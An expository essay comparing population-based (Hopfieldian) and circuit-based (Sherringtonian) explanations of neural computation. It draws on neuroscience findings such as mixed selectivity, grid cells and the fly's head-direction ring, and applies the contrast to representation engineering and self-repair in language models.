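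"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" compares several ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is, in Meta's open model LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. It tests whether each direction predicts utility, whether strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model writes, and whether removing it lowers accuracy. The results show why correlation is not enough. Logistic regression, a standard method for training a classifier, found the direction that predicted utility most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing that direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" passed the first two tests, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. PCA did reasonably well on all three. The best method was the difference between the average activations for high- and low-utility examples,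 which requires labels.

Manipulation experiments also need a comparison, since almost any large change to the activations will alter the output. In an experiment on memorization, LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3 percent of well-known quotations word for word. Adding a vector with shuffled components left this figure above 85 percent, whereas subtracting a memorization vector found from the opening lines of famous books lowered it to 37.9 percent. The same subtraction lowered accuracy on the dates of historical events only from 97.2 to 96.2 percent. This is good evidence that the direction has a fairly specific effect. However, the paper consists mostly of correlation and manipulation experiments, which don't settle whether reading vectors are reliable enough to count as the model's own representations.

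The best-known result in 2023 concerned TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its multiple-choice version, the standard procedure selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 35.9 percent this way. Zou and colleagues raised the score to 54.0 percent, the 18.1-point gain they announce in their introduction. Adding the reading vector raised it only to 42.4 percent, and fine-tuning a small set of extra weights toward the desired activations raised it to 47.5. The best score came from a "contrast vector", the difference between the activations for the current input under a truthful and an untruthful prompt. This vector has to be recalculated for every input, and using it took more than three times the computation.

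Reading the activations without changing them also improved accuracy, most clearly in the 70B model. That model scored 29.9 percent by the standard procedure, 59.2 when the researchers asked it to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, and up to 69.8 with LAT. In the 13B model, asking in words gave 50.3 percent and LAT between 49.6 and 54.2, depending on the stimuli. Asking in words therefore achieved much of the improvement over the standard procedure without reading the activations.

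### Missing layers and backup heads

The third premise is the only one based on experiments on artificial networks. Its main source is *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, by Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016). They studied image classifiers called residual networks, in which each module adds its output to its input, as the layers of a transformer do. Deleting any one layer from a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting a single module from a 54-module residual network hardly changed its accuracy. The exceptions were the few modules that reduce the resolution of the image, where deletion caused a modest drop.

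Their explanation is about wiring. In a two-module network, the output is

*y*₂ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)).

In a network with two modules, a signal can pass through or bypass each one, so there are four paths. With *n* modules there are 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one module leaves half of them intact. A conventional network has a single path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it. Deleting ten modules from a 54-module network left 2⁴⁴ paths and an error rate of around 20 percent. The robustness therefore comes from a specific pattern of connections, the bypasses, and a Sherringtonian can cite this evidence as readily as a Hopfieldian.

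Zou and colleagues also cite research on iterative refinement, including *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016). On this account, an early layer produces a rough estimate of a representation and the next few layers improve it. Losing one of those later layers makes the estimate less precise but doesn't destroy it. This suits the Hopfieldian view, because the process is easy to picture as a state moving toward its final position. But each correction still depends on particular weights, so the account doesn't settle whether the Hopfieldian or the Sherringtonian description is more fundamental.

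McGrath and colleagues provide the evidence from language models. They gave a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with their output on an unrelated prompt, then did the same for the MLPs. They compared two measures of a component's importance. Its direct effect is what its own output contributes to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the component is removed and the rest of the network can change in response.

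For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer also disturbs the layers that rely on it. When one attention layer was removed, a later one often contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Removing early layers still had large total effects, so some layers of this model could not be removed without harm.

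As an example of such compensation, suppose that head A adds 2 points to the right answer's score, while head B adds nothing when A is working but 1.4 points when A is removed. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.6, so a researcher who looked only at that drop would underrate A. The correct description is still a circuit, in which B's output depends on what A writes to the residual stream. Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads by tracing the circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, uses to complete a sentence with the name of the person who is given something. McGrath and colleagues cite this as the same phenomenon. In their own example, the other attention layers barely changed, which suggests that the compensation was fairly local rather than spread over the whole network.

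Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the evidence of self-repair to single heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, the model's prediction improved without the head.

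Part of the repair involved no backup component. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a factor *S* proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor *S*′ and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda show that if nothing else responds,

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

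With an original score of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 percent change in scale makes up for more than half the loss. They estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. They also traced part of the remainder to small sets of MLP neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

Of these findings, the rescaling best fits the Hopfieldian view, because it depends on the length of the whole vector and not on which components produced it. The backup heads and the small sets of neurons fit the Sherringtonian view at least as well. Together the findings rule out circuit accounts in which every task has a single chain of indispensable components, but not circuits with redundant parts. They also do not show that the network's state returns to its former path after a component is removed, which would support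 the Hopfieldian view more strongly. McGrath and colleagues measured the effect on the answer's score and left open whether later layers also replace the missing features.

Neither view settles which layer is responsible for an answer when one layer produces it in the intact network but another would have produced it without the first. A similar question arises about the monkeys that recovered their ability to judge motion while the parietal area LIP was still silent. When a system still works after damage, this shows what it can do without the damaged part, but is much weaker evidence of what that part did before.

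### Emergence and the choice of units

For the fourth premise, Zou and colleagues draw on the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different", which argues that complex phenomena need more than bottom-up explanation. Andy Zou uses the example of a gas in his talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*. A gas consists of innumerable particles in chaotic motion, yet a short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature, and people can use it without tracking the particles.

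Few people would deny that such levels exist. Their existence is a reason to look above the single neuron, but it does not by itself favour representations over circuits, because circuits have emergent properties too, such as the rhythm of the half-centre model. In the appendix, Zou and colleagues define emergent phenomena as those "not found in their parts". A circuit's properties can fit this definition, because a circuit includes the connections between its parts.

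The gas law works because its few quantities determine one another. For a fixed amount of gas, the volume and temperature fix the pressure, whichever particles happen to be where. A reading vector offers less than that, since it measures one quantity and includes no law relating it to others. The nearest thing to such a law in the paper is an experiment on risk, which Zou and colleagues define as expected loss:

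risk = the average, over possible outcomes, of max(0, −utility).

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" reports separate reading vectors for utility, probability and risk in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Risk can also be calculated from the other two. If an action has a 10 percent chance of an outcome with utility −5 and otherwise turns out well, its risk is 0.5. A larger model wrote five plausible consequences for each action, and the paper calculates the action's risk from their utility and probability scores. After a logarithmic transformation, the calculated risk correlated with the risk read directly from the model, most clearly in the earlier layers.

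If relations like this held widely, they would support the fourth premise much better than the analogy with gases does. Researchers could then predict one high-level quantity from others without examining the weights. This experiment shows only a correlation, and a second model supplied the consequences. It does not show that the first model computes risk from utility and probability.

### What changed on the way from neuroscience

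Barack and Krakauer's Hopfieldian view treats computation as movement within or between spaces, whereas LAT finds a single direction and applies it to every input. This leaves out most of the dynamics, though Zou and colleagues do plot the paths that activations take, token by token, as a model reads about pleasant and unpleasant situations. Their honesty scans also show a score for every layer and token, which projects the trajectory onto one axis. They do not try to explain why the state moves as it does, and they leave trajectories, manifolds and state spaces to future work. Unlike the reading vector, the contrast vector varies with the input, but it is still a difference between two states and does not describe how one becomes the other.

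Representation engineering also changed the kind of claim being made. Barack and Krakauer make a claim about what explains cognition at the first level, whereas Zou and colleagues recommend a research strategy and defend it largely by its results. The strategy and the explanatory claim can succeed or fail separately. For example, adding a vector might make a model more truthful even if circuits better explain why this works. The gain on TruthfulQA is therefore evidence for the strategy, and only indirectly for the Hopfieldian view.

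Zou and colleagues also state that the Hopfieldian view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". This is hard to accept as it stands, given the earlier research they survey. That research includes the word vectors of 2013, in which relations between meanings correspond to directions; linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations; and concept activation vectors, which represent a human concept as a direction in activation space. Other researchers had already steered language models by adding the difference between two activation vectors, and Zou and colleagues use a variant of that method as a baseline. They describe their paper as building on a "long line of work" and characterizing an *emerging* area.

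Machine learning perhaps lacked an explicit programme that treated such methods as an alternative to circuit research and set standards for testing them, and in that sense the claim is reasonable. If "analogue" means an account of computation as movement through representational spaces, the claim may be closer to the truth, but LAT doesn't supply such an account either.

### Later uses of the two labels

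Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View*, tried to restore the idea of movement. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, for instance by adding "let's think step by step". Hu and colleagues treat this added text as the stimulus and the model's response as the action. For each question, they record the activations at the last token of the prompt with and without the stimulus, and take the difference at each of several layers *k*:

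*h*ₖ(with stimulus) − *h*ₖ(without stimulus).

They call the collected differences "neural populations", derive low-dimensional representation spaces from them, and describe reasoning as movement between these spaces. They use the spaces to locate errors in a chain of reasoning and to steer the model so that its reasoning depends less on the prompt's exact wording.

The procedure closely resembles LAT, and the neuroscientific terms fit it loosely. In neuroscience a population is a set of neurons, whereas here it is a set of differences between activation vectors. Hu and colleagues define the Hopfieldian view partly by basins of attraction, the regions from which a state moves toward an attractor, but they leave attractors and state space to future work. They also support the comparison by noting that the prompt changes the course of the activations without changing the model's parameters.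 Every prompt does this, so the observation cannot explain why this kind of prompt helps with reasoning.

As the distinction spread, writers began to describe the Hopfieldian view as the established one. Hu and colleagues call it "generally considered more advanced", citing Barack and Krakauer. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, it has displaced the Sherringtonian emphasis in much of neuroscience, and a similar shift in AI research suggests that AI researchers can learn from neuroscience's experience. But Barack and Krakauer were arguing for the Hopfieldian view, and they wrote in 2021 that many researchers still held the Sherringtonian one. Their paper is therefore weak evidence that most neuroscientists have adopted the Hopfieldian view.

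Other papers, including *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) and *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026), have used the labels without adopting the argument for RepE.

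## The case for explaining cognition by populations, and the replies

Barack and Krakauer argue that the Hopfieldian view explains complex cognition better than the Sherringtonian view does. Their argument has roughly four premises. First, cognition is computation over representations, which have contents, meaning they are about something. Second, a first-level explanation of cognition must identify what carries these contents and how the brain transforms them. Third, on the Sherringtonian view, only single nodes can carry contents. Fourth, cognition involves contents and computations that populations can handle but single nodes cannot. Most of the dispute concerns the last two premises.

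### Exclusive-or

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, use the exclusive-or problem to explain why the brain might need mixed selectivity. Suppose that an animal should respond if a sound is loud or an image has high contrast, but not if both or neither is the case. The firing rate of one neuron, *x*, rises with loudness, and that of another, *y*, rises with contrast. If low is 0 and high is 1, the four conditions form the corners of a square. A linear readout neuron fires when *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* exceeds a threshold *T*, so a correct response requires:

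- neither: 0 ≤ *T*
- loud sound only: *w*₁ > *T*
- high contrast only: *w*₂ > *T*
- both: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *T*

Adding the second and third lines gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*T*. Since *T* is not negative, 2*T* is at least *T*, which contradicts the fourth line. Geometrically, no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two. Adding a third neuron whose rate is a weighted sum of *x* and *y* doesn't help, because it only tilts the square in three-dimensional space.

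A nonlinear third neuron does help. If it fires only when the sound is loud *and* the contrast is high, the four points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate the two classes. A linear readout can now make all 16 possible divisions of the four conditions, compared with 14 when the points formed a square.

The difference grows as the task variables take more values. Two variables with *k* values each make *k*² conditions, but the activity of neurons that each respond to only one variable spans at most 2*k* − 1 dimensions, counting an offset from the origin as one of them. With ten values each, that is 19 dimensions for 100 conditions. Fusi and colleagues conclude that the activity of a mixed-selectivity neuron is informative only alongside the activity of other neurons.

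The proof applies only to a readout that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Real neurons can do more, as Barack and Krakauer themselves point out. In their example, neuron C receives input from A with weight −1 and from B with weight +1, and fires when the absolute value of the total exceeds 0.5. Either input alone makes C fire, but the two together cancel out.

Some human neurons may achieve this by other means. Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its input, in human cortical tissue outside the body. They found electrical pulses that were largest when the stimulus just reached the threshold and smaller when it was stronger. Such a dendrite can respond to one input alone but not to two together. Shapira, Aizenbud and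 colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that within a single modelled cell, one dendrite can compute something like exclusive-or, while the cell body computes "or" and other dendrites compute "and".

The recordings showed the unusual pulses, but the exclusive-or computation came from a model that Gidon and colleagues had constrained with their data, as Li, Sun and Zang (2026) note in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*. In Li, Sun and Zang's simulations of three human neurons, the computation worked when synapses were active at irregular, independent times and failed when all the synapses in an input pathway were active at once. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the recordings, said in a news report reposted by ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, that researchers do not know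 how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active. A single cortical neuron can plausibly compute exclusive-or, but nobody has shown that cognition relies on this ability.

Barack and Krakauer reply that this solution does not scale. If every exclusive-or problem needs its own specially connected cells, the brain becomes a giant look-up table. They are partly right. The 24 conditions of the monkeys' memory task can be divided into two classes in 16.8 million ways. A separate circuit for each would be absurd, whereas a population with 24 dimensions can support them all. But each division still needs its own readout weights, which are also connections. The population needs about as many neurons as there are conditions, and every additional yes-or-no variable doubles that number, so twenty such variables would take about a million neurons. The population's real advantage is that the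 same neurons can be used for new responses.

The third neuron in the example is also a node with specific inputs, so a Sherringtonian can describe the whole solution as a two-layer circuit. The exclusive-or argument therefore rules out networks in which each neuron responds to one variable and connects directly to a simple readout, but the Sherringtonian view allows many other networks.

### A circuit for every meaning

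A person may make the same wave to greet someone or to call for help. Barack and Krakauer argue that if only single nodes carry contents, each meaning needs its own node and therefore its own pathway to the hand. Having a separate pathway for every reason for every movement would exhaust the brain's resources. One node could instead carry several contents, with one range of firing rates meaning "bear" and the next "briar", but Barack and Krakauer doubt that the brain could easily use such a scheme.

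Pathways can share parts, however. A separate pathway for each pairing of 20 reasons with 20 movements would require 400 pathways, but connecting 20 nodes for reasons to 20 nodes for movements requires only 40 nodes, with up to 400 connections. When a reason node connects to several movement nodes, the brain must then select one movement. Barack and Krakauer say nobody has described how connections could change fast enough to perform computations, but other nodes could make the selection instead by inhibiting the unwanted movements.

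It is less clear whether Sherringtonians are committed to one content per node. Barack and Krakauer include this commitment in their definition, but they also let Sherringtonians accept population codes in which each neuron has a particular role. Ten nodes that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint patterns, so if patterns can carry contents, the shortage of nodes is largely no longer a problem.

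Some defenders of circuits already explain cognition by groups of neurons. In *Thinking in circuits*, Pulvermüller, Garagnani and Wennekers (2014) explain it by cell assemblies, which are sets of neurons connected more strongly to each other than to other neurons. They cite estimates that an assembly contains between hundreds and about 100,000 of the cortex's more than ten billion neurons, and assemblies can overlap. On this account, the group as a whole carries the content, and the connections determine which neurons form a group. The argument from dedicated circuits counts against a strict version of the Sherringtonian view, but not against this one.

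There is good evidence that brains use the same neurons to represent different things. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports recordings from people who chased prey in a virtual game. The same hippocampal neurons tracked the player, two prey, a predator and the player's gaze, using different subspaces (sets of directions within the state space) to keep them apart. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes a similar finding about movement by Kaufman and colleagues. Many neurons are active both when an animal prepares a movement and when it carries it out, but the two kinds of activity occupy dimensions at right angles to each other.

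A toy example shows how an arm could stay still during preparation. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of the changes in two neurons' firing rates. If one rate rises by 5 and the other falls by 5 during preparation, the changes cancel and the muscle doesn't respond, whereas if both rise by 5, the total change is 10. A Hopfieldian would explain the stillness by the direction in which the population's state moves. But the changes cancel only because the muscle gives both neurons equal weight, so here too the explanation depends partly on the wiring.

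### "Snow is white"

Barack and Krakauer consider two ways a Sherringtonian brain could represent the thought that snow is white. In the first, a single node carries the whole thought. They find this incredible and call it a radical version of the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. In the second, separate nodes stand for snow, white and the relation between them. They object that nothing would then represent the complete thought, because on the Sherringtonian view only single nodes carry contents.

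The objection depends entirely on that last restriction. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini does not accept it in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*. He holds that the representations of single neurons combine into those of populations, and that a population's content depends largely on the contents of its parts and how they combine. On this account, neurons and populations can both have contents, though he allows that the contents of some manifolds may be hard to break down.

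A set of active nodes is still not enough, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would activate the same nodes for dog, man and biting. One proposal, which Pulvermüller and colleagues favour, is that assemblies temporarily synchronize. For example, the assemblies for "green" and "banana" would synchronize when someone sees a green banana.

They think activation vectors face worse problems. If two concepts are active at once, the result is a sum or average that may resemble neither. A single vector for "rabbit" also can't represent two rabbits. If the vector is (4, 1), two rabbits give (8, 2), which could also mean the animal sees one rabbit very clearly.

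This is a serious problem when both rabbits are represented along the same directions in state space. The hippocampal recordings suggest a solution, since the neurons tracked two prey at once in different subspaces. A Hopfieldian still has to explain how the brain assigns each animal to its subspace. Similarly, assigning the sentence "snow is white" to one region of a state space does not explain how that region relates to the regions for "snow" and "white".

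*Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* (2016) argues for a return to the neuron doctrine. It claims that a pattern can have meaning only for something that receives the whole pattern at once, and that neurons are the units in the brain that do this. A distributed pattern could then have complex content, but only as input to a cell. Hopfieldians can reply that no single unit needs to receive the whole pattern, since different cells could each use part of it.

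### Generality

Barack and Krakauer also argue that the Hopfieldian view covers more systems than the Sherringtonian view. Any system that works node by node can also be described as moving through a space, but some cognitive systems may have no node-to-node description.

In the half-centre model of rhythmic movement, the firing rates of the two groups of neurons define a point in a plane, and the rhythm is the path that the point repeats. *Spaces in the Brain* (2016) suggests that a spatial code is implicit in most neural mechanisms. In its example from the motor cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to one direction of movement. Adding up these directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron responds, gives the direction in which the arm will move.

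But the ease of redescription is also a weakness, because a description that fits every system rules out nothing about any of them. The temperatures in three cities define a moving point in a three-dimensional space, but this does not explain the weather. Generality therefore adds little to the Hopfieldian view's explanatory content, which comes from claims that could turn out false. For example, one definition of a neural manifold, in The Transmitter, assumes that population activity stays on a surface, that the surface is smooth and continuous, and that it has fewer intrinsic dimensions than the full population. Recordings could count against each of these assumptions. The hypothesis that monkeys make errors when dimensionality falls could also turn out false.

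The second half is more doubtful. A brain consists of connected cells, so some description of cells and connections, however long, accounts for any path its state takes. But there may be no description in which every node has a content of its own. That possibility raises the dispute about complex contents again, so the argument from generality provides no independent support.

### Grid cells, concept cells and wiring

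Findings about single cells have long favoured the Sherringtonian view. Grid cells, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, and many neuroscientists think they help form a map of the environment. It seems odd to say that these cells explain navigation only at a second level.

Barack and Krakauer give two answers. A cell's activity may correlate with location without performing any computation about it. They also argue that grid cells result from a population's solution to a problem, namely keeping track of position from one's own movements. The best solution corresponds to a ring in a mathematical space of spatial frequencies, and networks that implement the ring develop grid cells. (The joint activity of real grid cells also has a distinctive shape, that of a doughnut.)

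The second answer is incomplete because the shape of a population's activity cannot by itself explain why individual cells have grid-like responses. As *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) explains for sensory variables, the tuning curves of single neurons jointly determine that shape. But different sets of tuning curves can produce the same shape. For example, a ring could lie at a different angle in state space without changing shape, and every neuron would then have a different tuning curve.

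Concept cells raise the same issue in people. These neurons respond to a particular person or thing, such as a celebrity, across different pictures and even the written name. They look like the grandmother cells that Barack and Krakauer do not find credible. But if only one cell in a billion responded to a given person, a researcher who recorded 100 cells would have a one in ten million chance of finding it. Researchers do find such cells, which suggests that many cells respond to each concept and that each cell may respond to several concepts. This is compatible with both a sparse population code and cell assemblies, so concept cells are not evidence for one view over the other.

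The third objection is that connections would not be so specific if they mattered so little. The brain has dozens of regions with specific pathways between them, some of which may be genetically determined. The main Hopfieldian answer is that wiring explains the dynamics of each region, and the dynamics explain cognition. Another is that populations may need particular connections to one another without needing particular connections between individual neurons.

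Paul Weiss and Karl Lashley, earlier critics of Sherrington's picture, denied both that neurons have specialized functions and that their synapses are specific, as *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* (2024) recounts. Barack and Krakauer do not need to deny either claim, and they explicitly allow functions to belong to particular regions.

### What other neuroscientists make of the distinction

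In 2015 Rafael Yuste proposed that ensembles or circuits, rather than single neurons, might be the brain's functional units. Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham named the "neural population doctrine" in 2019, and Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden applied it to cognitive neuroscience in 2021. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), which traces this history, finds that the proposals all emphasize interactions between neurons, without which there would be little reason to study populations. This complicates a strict contrast between the Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian views, because the Sherringtonian view also explains cognition by interactions. Sherrington himself described the brain as a "million-fold democracy", and *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* (2022) treats this idea as a source of population coding.

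The doctrine also combines claims that need separate evidence. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) distinguishes the mixed selectivity of single neurons, population trajectories, subspaces from which a linear readout can extract information, manifolds, and attractor-like dynamics. It treats only attractor-like dynamics, which constrain how activity evolves, as candidate mechanisms. Finding mixed selectivity or a manifold does not show that there is an attractor.

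For the 2023 debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, Lin and colleagues wrote that the Hopfieldian approach had yet to incorporate the different functions of distinct cell types, the origin and benefits of tuning curves, and the circuit mechanisms that produce representational spaces. Hopfield's original network has only one type of neuron. Lin and colleagues hoped that clearer models would help identify the kinds of circuit that suit each approach. They thus treat the choice between approaches partly as an empirical question about particular circuits, whereas Barack and Krakauer treat it as a question about how to explain cognition in general.

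Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, argues more forcefully for the importance of single cells. He estimates that one neuron has roughly the processing capacity of an entire artificial network from the 1990s. He also doubts that synapses alone can store long-term memories. Some memories last a lifetime, but a synapse stays strengthened for only hours or days, and changes to the dendritic spines that hold most excitatory synapses probably last a few months at most. His case for individual neurons therefore does not support treating them as simple nodes whose weights store all of a network's information. He nevertheless calls it a mistake to study only cells or only networks.

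Even if single cells are computationally powerful, that would not settle whether cognition should be explained by cells or by populations. Barack and Krakauer suggest that future explanations may use state spaces at every scale from the molecule to the whole brain, and the many compartments of one dendritic tree could have their own state space. Krakauer denies that either neurons or neural circuits are the ultimate objects of explanation in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, and compares them to subatomic particles.

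### Replacement, reduction or division

Barack and Krakauer consider several ways the dispute could end. In the first, the Hopfieldian view replaces the Sherringtonian one, as in the scientific revolutions that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn described. They present exclusive-or and the varied responses of prefrontal neurons as the kind of problem that starts a revolution. The varied responses are the better candidate, because single neurons and small circuits can compute exclusive-or.

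The second possibility is reduction, in which Sherringtonians explain every cognitive operation in terms of cells and local connections. Barack and Krakauer regard insect research, which uses powerful new tools to study small nervous systems, as an attempt at this. They doubt that it can explain the contents of thought. But explaining how connections produce a representational space would be valuable even if the explanation stayed at the second level.

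Third, each view could be right about different parts of the brain. Older or more specialized structures, such as the brainstem and spinal cord, may contain circuits that evolved for fixed jobs, while newer and more flexible areas may work through populations. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, by Posani, Wang and colleagues, partly tests this idea within the cortex, using recordings of more than 14,000 units in 43 regions of the mouse brain. Only a few primary sensory areas had neurons that fell into functionally distinct groups, and the representations of task variables had more dimensions in cognitive regions. This fits a gradual version of the division. But a measure of how many ways a linear readout could divide the activity patterns was close to its maximum in every region, including the sensory ones, so the cortex does not split neatly into Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian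 parts.

A division would also need a theory of how the parts work together. Information reaches the flexible areas through sense organs with specific wiring, and the output of those areas must pass through specific circuits to reach the muscles. Barack and Krakauer call for a theory of this interface but do not supply one.

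## Whether circuit and manifold explanations compete

Barack and Krakauer treat circuits and manifolds as rival starting points for an explanation, while Langdon and colleagues argue that the two are "inseparable". Tatiana Engel, one of Langdon's co-authors, recalls in a podcast interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 226 Tatiana Engel*, 2025) that they wrote their article in response to Barack and Krakauer's, with which they "strongly disagreed".

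Langdon and colleagues claim that wiring gives rise to manifolds and that a manifold explains little until researchers link it to a circuit. Barack and Krakauer also accept the first claim, but the second is disputed. Langdon and colleagues regard an unlinked manifold as a mere description because it does not predict what will happen when an experimenter interferes with the network.

### The fly's compass

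Their best case is the system that keeps track of a fruit fly's heading. E-PG neurons fill the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the fly's brain, and only a small group of neighbouring neurons is active at any moment. This bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, so its position indicates the fly's heading. Experimenters can watch the bump by imaging calcium, which rises in active neurons. As *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) explains, the bump persists when the fly stops moving and follows the fly's turns even in darkness. As the bump moves, the neurons' joint activity traces out a ring manifold in state space.

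Theorists had proposed a circuit for this job more than 20 years before anyone traced the wiring. Their ring attractor model arranges the cells in a circle by the direction each represents. Every cell excites its near neighbours, while inhibition spreads evenly over the whole ring. The local excitation sustains a bump of activity without input, and the global inhibition prevents a second bump from forming. When experimenters used light to create a bump elsewhere on a fly's ring, the original one disappeared, as the model predicts.

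The circuit must also move the bump, so the model adds two groups of rotation cells. Each rotation cell receives input from one head-direction cell and excites that cell's neighbour, clockwise in one group and counterclockwise in the other. In the fly, P-EN neurons do this. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans et al., 2017) describes the anatomy that makes it possible. Each E-PG neuron appears to carry signals from one of 16 wedges of the ellipsoid body to one compartment of a second structure, the protocerebral bridge. A P-EN neuron with its dendrites in that compartment sends signals back to a shifted position in the ellipsoid body, further clockwise if the neuron is on the left side of the bridge and further counterclockwise if it is on the right.

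Suppose the left and right P-EN neurons near the bump both fire 10 times per second. Their effects balance, and the bump stays where it is. If a turn raises the left rate to 15 and lowers the right rate to 5, the E-PG neurons on the clockwise side receive more excitation and become more active. Inhibition silences the neurons at the trailing edge, and the bump moves clockwise. The newly active E-PG neurons then drive the next P-EN neurons, so the bump keeps moving until the two rates are equal again. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (2024) uses such an imbalance to move the bump in a simulated insect brain. The circuit thereby computes heading by adding up angular velocity over time.

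Langdon and colleagues call this a "perfect correspondence" between circuit, manifold and behaviour. Electron microscopy supports the circuit's general layout. According to *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021), the connections follow a consistent pattern around the whole ellipsoid body, and two types of neuron at the edges of the network may close the ring by joining its ends.

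The details are less settled. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* (2020) points out that P-EN neurons both excite neighbouring positions and receive the velocity signal, two functions that separate cells perform in the older models. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (2018) finds strong support for the connection from P-EN to E-PG neurons, but suggests that the reverse connection may run through a third type, the Δ7 neurons. The source of the global inhibition is also an open question. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (2023) compares models in which ring neurons supply it with models in which Δ7 neurons do.

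Specific cells with specific connections explain how the fly's brain stores and updates its heading, which is the kind of explanation a Sherringtonian hopes for. A Hopfieldian can reply that each candidate circuit works because it produces a ring of stable states and a way to move along that ring. In the fly, each explanation makes the other more informative, and researchers had little reason to choose between them.

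### Rings and tori without known circuits

Mice have the ring manifold too, but nobody has found the circuit behind it. Their head-direction cells are scattered over many brain regions with no apparent circular layout, and some respond to several directions. The ring attractor model doesn't require a circular layout, because the ring depends on how the cells are connected rather than where they are. But in some other models, inhibition between rotation cells and head-direction cells produces the same ring without any excitation among the head-direction cells. These models fit the evidence from rodents better, because studies have not found strong connections among the head-direction cells.

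Grid cells raise a similar problem in two dimensions. Each cell fires at the corners of a regular grid of triangles across the floor. The cells form groups, called modules, whose members share spacing and orientation and differ only in the position of their grids. As the animal walks along one of the grid's directions, the activity of the whole module repeats after every period of the grid, so one patch of floor is enough to describe that activity. Joining two opposite edges of the patch gives a tube, and joining the ends of the tube gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

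Recordings from thousands of grid cells in rats confirmed that their joint activity forms a torus. The torus kept its shape in different environments and during sleep. Each cell kept its preferred place on the torus, even when its firing pattern across the floor changed. If grid cells got their patterns from external input, changing the environment should disturb the relations between them. Langdon and colleagues therefore conclude that connections among the cells probably generate the torus. It is still unknown which connections do this, because an attractor network can produce a torus from a sheet of cells whether or not the sheet's opposite edges connect. Cooling the cortex, which slows neurons, or altering inhibition with drugs could help identify the circuit, because the effects on pairs of cells should differ between the candidate circuits.

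Such a circuit can be hard to detect in an artificial network. Researchers can train a recurrent neural network (RNN), whose units feed their activity back to one another, to track its position from its own movements. Its units can then develop grid-like responses. The connections of any single unit look random, but when the units are sorted by the position of their grids, the average connections over many units show local excitation and global inhibition, as in the attractor models. The researchers could find this structure because they had an idea of what to look for from the older models.

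### Low-rank connectivity and latent circuits

Navigation is a favourable case because most of these cells have an obvious place on the manifold, whereas neurons in the prefrontal cortex usually do not. While an animal holds something in working memory, only about 5 to 10 percent of these prefrontal neurons fire steadily, and the activity of the rest varies in complicated ways. Classical circuit models of memory and decisions cannot reproduce this because they give every neuron in a cluster the same tuning. Langdon and colleagues suggest keeping the idea of a circuit but redefining each node as a pattern of activity spread over the whole population.

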